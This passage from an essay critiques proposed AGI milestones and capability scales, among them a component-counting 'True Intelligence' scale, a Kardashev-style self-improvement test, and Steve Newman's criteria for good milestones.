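Some researchers still want milestones based on how a system works. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that scales such as "Levels of AGI" give researchers no clear direction about what to build. They define an AI's level as the number of five components it has:

- senses that combine information from a body or a realistic simulation;
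- basic built-in drives;
- a store of concepts that it reorganises as it learns;
- closely connected expert modules;
- a layer that coordinates the others and monitors the system's own thinking.

A component counts only if inspectors can identify it as a distinct part of the system and see it perform its function. This would exclude a program that merely imitates self-monitoring. A team at level 3 could also see which two parts it still needed to build. Yudkowsky wanted his list to serve much the same purpose.

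The levels are less orderly than they look. A "level 3" system has any three of the five components, which allows ten combinations, and two of these can have only one component in common. For example, one system could have senses, drives and a concept store, while another has a concept store, expert modules and a coordinator. Both would be at level 3 because the scale only counts components.

Requiring distinct parts is a bigger problem. A single neural network might monitor its own reasoning well without a separate module for it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu would not count this as a component, so a very capable model could get a low level just because its abilities are spread throughout the network. They would need evidence that separate modules work better, and the success of large language models makes that harder to argue. The proposal is still useful as a plan for building that kind of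 system, but it is a poor way to rank other systems.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) combines the two approaches. To reach its self-improving level, a system must keep raising its capability relative to the resources it uses for at least seven days in a row, in at least one domain, and auditors must be able to inspect a record of its changes. Goertzel and Yudkowsky would have recognised this as a milestone for self-modification, and it comes closer to the precise tasks and measures that Szegedy demanded. But the test needs to set a minimum improvement, because any gain above zero is enough. A program that got very slightly better at one puzzle each day for a week could meet the improvement requirement.

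In Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, Steve Newman wanted a milestone to be clear and easy to evaluate, to indicate real economic or social impact, to test the ability of interest directly, and to resist solutions that miss the point. It is hard to meet all these criteria at once. Yudkowsky's "number" step resists such solutions well because he banned special-purpose code, but it is a poor indicator of impact. Passing a bar exam is easy to evaluate, but it tests the ability to practise law only indirectly.

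Newman also found a problem the early planners had not faced. If a milestone is the share of advertised freelance jobs that AI can do, people will stop advertising the jobs that AI does cheaply. Only the jobs it can't do will remain, so the score could stay near zero however good the AI becomes. Nilsson's measure, the fraction of paid jobs that AI can do, has the same weakness unless somebody sets the list of jobs in advance.

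One of Newman's suggestions was a software project that takes a skilled programmer a given number of hours, which is very close to METR's later unit. Only two of his milestones seemed to him to meet all his criteria: excelling at the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. The Putnam looks like a stand-in too, since few people are paid to sit exams. Laundry is the better choice, and in the humanoid test of November 2026 no model could finish it even in simulation.

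Morris and colleagues allowed for the older approach in a footnote, noting that research into the mechanisms inside trained networks might eventually let researchers measure processes as well as capabilities. Researchers could then look for a concept such as "number" in a model that was trained rather than assembled from parts, and test whether the model uses it. Yudkowsky's inspector needed the programmers' code, whereas a modern inspector would need the network's weights, which the companies with the most capable models do not usually publish.
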